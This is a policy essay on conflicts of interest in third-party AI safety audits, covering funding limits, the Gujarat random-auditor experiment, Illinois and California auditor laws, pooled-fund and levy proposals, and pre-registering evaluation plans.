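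Suppose an AI evaluator, Fernhill, gets $2 million of its $10 million income from a developer, Larkfield (both invented). Larkfield's share is 20%, which is over the 15% limit. Fernhill could comply by keeping Larkfield's fee and raising its total income to about $13.3 million, or by keeping its other $8 million and cutting Larkfield's fee to about $1.4 million.

This assumes that all of Fernhill's income is fees. If $6 million of it were donations, Larkfield would provide half of the fees, but losing Larkfield would still cost Fernhill only a fifth of its income. An AI rule should probably count all income, as well as free computing. If Larkfield also gave Fernhill $1 million of computing, its share would be $3 million of $11 million, or 27%.

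A commercial evaluator would struggle to meet the limit. If all its income came in equal fees from frontier developers, it would need at least seven of them as clients, and only a few companies build the most capable models. A nonprofit that charges no fees would meet the limit, even if a developer could end its access to models at any time.

A firm can also pass a test based on its total revenue while the people doing the audit depend heavily on the client. Enron's $52 million in fees was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion, but it mattered a great deal to Andersen's Houston office and to the partner in charge of the account. Under the accountants' code, firms should consider this kind of dependence, but the code sets no percentage for it.

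### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing how auditors are paid comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Polluting factories there had to hire a state-licensed private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the pollution regulator. Each factory chose its auditor and negotiated the fee.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different system, which the researchers ran with the regulator. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system. The other 240 went on choosing and paying their own auditors.

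Under the new system, the researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random. A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee, which was high enough to cover the cost of measuring properly. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of factories soon after the audit. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks.

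The researchers also back-checked factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the back-checks found that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

The new system made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully when the central fund was paying, so the improvement did not come from the new system attracting more honest people.

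The factories' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other group, enough to move a typical factory from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The largest reductions came from the worst polluters, which had the most reason to fear an accurate report. In 2015, the regulator adopted random assignment for the whole state.

The experiment introduced most of the changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. A government that copied only the central payment might get much less than the full effect.

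### What could carry over to AI

Fernhill's finances show how two of these changes would work. Suppose Fernhill finds a serious flaw in Larkfield's safety tests. Reporting the flaw would lower the chance that Larkfield renews its $2 million contract from 90% to 50%, an expected loss of $800,000 for Fernhill. If a central fund chose Fernhill's clients and paid the same fee whatever Fernhill found, reporting the flaw would not reduce its income.

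Back-checks instead make dishonesty more expensive. Suppose a second team rechecks one audit in five and has a 50% chance of finding a flaw that the first team left out of its report. If Fernhill would lose its licence and its whole $10 million income when caught, a false report would cost it an expected $1 million, which is more than it would lose by reporting honestly. If the second team rechecked only one audit in ten, the expected cost would be $500,000, and Fernhill would do better by leaving the flaw out.

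Central payment should carry over to AI audits most easily, because it works with any number of auditors. Random assignment is harder with few auditors, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) expects the pool of qualified ones to be small. Financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or enough independence from developers. If only three evaluators can test a model for biological risks, and one of them also sells consulting to its developer, the draw is between the other two. This would still stop the developer from picking the more lenient one, but each would audit the same developer about every other year and would have some reason to stay on good terms with its staff.

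Some back-checks may be easier for AI audits than for the factory audits in Gujarat, because a developer can keep an exact copy of a model for a second team to test, while a factory's emissions change from day to day. Judgements about a company's internal controls are harder to repeat, and paying auditors for matching a second opinion would be risky because that opinion might be wrong. A regulator could instead plant known errors in a sample of test records and count how many the auditor finds.

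The Gujarat system also relied on auditors being able to enter the factories. An AI developer that can refuse or cut short an evaluator's access keeps much of its power over the evaluator, no matter who pays. Central payment therefore needs to be combined with a legal right of access.

### Illinois and its annual audits

Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers when its governor signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. The requirement begins on 1 January 2028 and covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each company must hire an independent third party every year to check whether it has complied with the Act's main safety provisions, including its own published safety framework.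 The auditor does not have to decide whether a model is safe.

A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its size can depend on the result. Auditors have a right to all the material they reasonably need, although the developer can require them to read it at the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking.

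The audit report must name the people who worked on it, list any conflicts of interest they have, and describe how the auditor manages such conflicts. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report. The developer can remove trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. According to Latham & Watkins, only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

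These rules are stronger than most voluntary arrangements, particularly on access. But the developer still chooses its auditor, and nobody has to publish the fee. The Act does not define "financial interest". Shares would clearly count, but it is less clear whether a joint consulting business like Accenture's with Anthropic would. It is also unclear whether the rules cover a donor who owns the developer's shares, since the donor is neither the developer nor the auditor. The list of conflicts covers the individuals on the audit, so an evaluator could comply without reporting what its parent company earns from selling the developer's products.

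Illinois could have adopted stricter rules from the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires annual audits of the largest online platforms. Under the Act, an auditor must not have sold the platform related non-audit services in the year before the audit and must promise not to sell any in the year after. No auditor may audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years.

### California's rules for auditors

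Two California laws signed on 9 September 2026 regulate auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. SB 813, whose final text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates an optional official status called "independent verification organization". Holders may charge the companies they assess reasonable market rates, but their payment may not depend on the result. They must also be independent of those companies in their operations and management.

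Each year, these organisations must report to the state any change in their sources of funding that bears on their independence. The law does not expressly require a full list of funders, and a report of changes is of limited use to someone who does not know who the original funders were. The state agency that writes the application form could easily ask for a full list.

SB 813 makes an audit under the state's standards relevant, but not conclusive, in a lawsuit against a developer over harm from its AI. Developers therefore have a reason to pay for an audit that no law requires, and a stronger reason to want a favourable one.

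The other law, AB 1405, covers anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors will have to register with the state and may not take on an audit if they have an interest or relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They also may not seek or accept a job with the company during the audit. Earlier drafts would have stopped auditors from joining the company for 12 months afterwards, but the final law dropped that ban, so an auditor can write a lenient report and apply for a job at the company as soon as the audit ends.

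According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, audit firms also may not assess their own earlier work or assign anyone who was materially responsible for the subject of the audit at the company within the past 12 months.

On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order bringing some of the two laws' deadlines forward.

| Date | What happens | Original deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2027 | California publishes its criteria for independent verification organizations | 1 January 2028 |
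| 1 December 2027 | California's register of AI auditors opens | 1 January 2029 |
| 1 January 2028 | Annual audits begin in Illinois | Unchanged |
| 1 January 2029 | Unregistered auditors may no longer do audits covered by California's law | Unchanged |

The summary on Mondaq gives two different dates for the opening of the register, May 2027 and December 2027. December is almost certainly right. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) gives May for the verification criteria and December for the register. In The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework*, Newsom also describes the order as moving the oversight of auditors up by a full year, which fits December much better than May.

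The order also asked a panel of experts for further ideas. The panel's November recommendations, described in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, would require independent testing and let the state revoke the licences of auditors who were not independent enough. The panel also suggested that California consider assigning auditors to developers itself, an approach close to the Gujarat system. Legislators have not yet acted on the suggestion.

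### Commitments without a full audit law

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers can show that they comply. Under the code, developers should use independent outside evaluators as well as their own staff, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched and found nobody qualified. The second exception could apply often while evaluators are scarce.

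The bipartisan FRONTIER Act in the US Congress, which OpenAI supports, would place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) lists who would license and pay the auditors as a question for the next Congress. It also reports a warning from the Center for Democracy & Technology that such rules can become "regulatory moats", which protect large companies from smaller competitors. A leading developer's support for a bill therefore does not prove that the bill would be hard on developers.

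The White House accord of September 2026, in which AI executives promised to use outside auditors, is weaker than any of these laws. A committee of each company's board is to consider the auditor's reports, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that it has no legal weight.

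In November, OpenAI announced that four outside organisations would assess its models and safeguards. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the assessors' teams and choose which employees they speak to. One of the four, Apollo Research, will work inside the company for four months, but OpenAI can withhold information to protect security or intellectual property. Mother Jones' parent company has sued OpenAI, as the article discloses, so the magazine is not a neutral party. The terms it describes would be compatible with the accord, and the Illinois Act would not clearly prevent a developer from choosing the members of an audit team.

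### Who else could pay

In 2025, Tech Policy Press published the most detailed proposal for a pooled fund. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of what it invests in general-purpose AI, or about $10 million for a company investing $19 billion and $50 million for one investing $100 billion. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period.

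A pooled fund stops a developer from rewarding a lenient evaluator with more work, but a large contributor could still threaten to leave the fund. Suppose five developers contribute $50 million, $30 million, $20 million, $20 million and $10 million. The largest provides 38% of the total, so the fund depends on it more than Fernhill depends on Larkfield. The developers might also share an interest in lenient evaluators, and under the proposal an industry body would set up the fund.

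With a compulsory levy, companies could no longer threaten to stop paying into the fund. The US board that inspects financial auditors is already funded this way, so listed companies that dislike its reports can't reduce what they owe. Most members of the fund's governing board would also need to have no ties to developers, or the companies could still influence the fund through appointments.

Governments could pay evaluators directly from taxes, which would make them independent of developers but not of politicians. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) describes this difficulty at the US government's own AI testing centre, which has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre fired a new director within days in April, and by August it had stopped publishing its reports on AI models. Two former officials said its staff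 had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften the centre's findings to please the industry. A government may also want its own country's AI companies to succeed, or may use their products itself.

Philanthropy has paid for much of the work so far, and donors can fund investigations that neither companies nor politicians want. But Tech Policy Press considers this money too unpredictable to support a whole industry. METR raised $71 million in six months, which suggests that donors can be generous when a subject is in the news, but it doesn't suggest that they will pay for routine audits every year. Donors may also hold shares in the companies under review, as the dispute over METR showed.

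A levy seems best for audits that the law requires, because it is predictable and no single company can withdraw it. Governments could pay for the back-checks, which cost far less. Donations could then go to unusual research and to critics who check the auditors' work.

None of these arrangements would end evaluators' fear of losing access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator who wrote AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they have to be careful because they want developers to let them back in.

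### Fixing the methods in advance

Some bias can be reduced without changing who pays. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by a US public agency, the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards.

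The main change was that researchers publicly registered the later trials and named the main outcome in advance. In 12 of the 25 later trials, they found a significant benefit on some other outcome related to heart disease. If they had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the data, about half of these trials could have looked successful.

Kaplan and Irvin found no link between a company's co-sponsorship and a trial's success, and the share of trials that used a placebo had not changed. However, standard treatment for heart disease had improved, so new drugs had less to add. The comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from that of other changes around 2000. Still, the fall was very large, and it occurred in trials with a public funder, where a funding line alone would have given readers little reason for suspicion.

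An AI evaluator could do something similar by depositing a plan with a third party before it receives a model. The plan would list the version to be tested, the tests, the number of attempts at each, and the score that would count as dangerous. The third party would have to keep the plan sealed until the report came out, because a developer that saw it could train the model to pass. The register would show only the evaluator, the developer and the date. If no report followed, readers would know that somebody had abandoned or blocked the report.

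Evaluators often make their most important discoveries by following up something unexpected, so a plan should not stop them from adding tests, as long as they label those tests as unplanned. Registration would not help if the developer had set the plan's scope and made it too narrow from the start.

### Choosing between disclosure, a ban and a different way of paying

Banning a tie is usually best when the researcher or auditor could give it up and still do the work, and when it is strong enough to affect a reasonable person's judgement. A ban then does little harm to the work, and readers no longer have to guess how far to discount it.

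Banning a tie that the work depends on would end the work too. In that case, the rule should instead take away the other party's power to use the tie as a reward or a threat, for example by having someone else choose and pay the auditor.

Disclosure alone is enough when the tie is weak or long past, or when readers can check the work themselves. It should also accompany the other two measures, because nobody can enforce a ban on owning shares without knowing who owns them.

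| Tie | Best response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Company grant for a study with public data and methods | Disclose | Other researchers can repeat the analysis |
| Former job at the developer, with no shares left | Disclose, and keep the person off their own past work | Former staff have useful knowledge |
| Shares in the audited company | Ban | The auditor can sell them |
| Pay that depends on the findings | Ban | A fixed fee pays for the same work |
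| Consulting for the audited company | Ban during the audit and for a year on either side | Other firms can do the consulting |
| Audit fee | Restructure through a levy and assigned auditors | Someone has to pay |
| Permission to see an unreleased model | Restructure through a legal right of access | No one can do the audit without it |
| Sponsor's control over a trial's data | Restructure so that the university holds the data | Readers can't detect what the sponsor leaves out |

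Banning auditors from consulting for the companies they audit or owning their shares could at first leave too few people to audit AI. A regulator could then allow a named exception if it published the reason, had an expert with no conflict of interest review the work, and set an end date. Without an end date, auditors would have little reason to give up their financial ties, and other firms would have little reason to train people to replace them.
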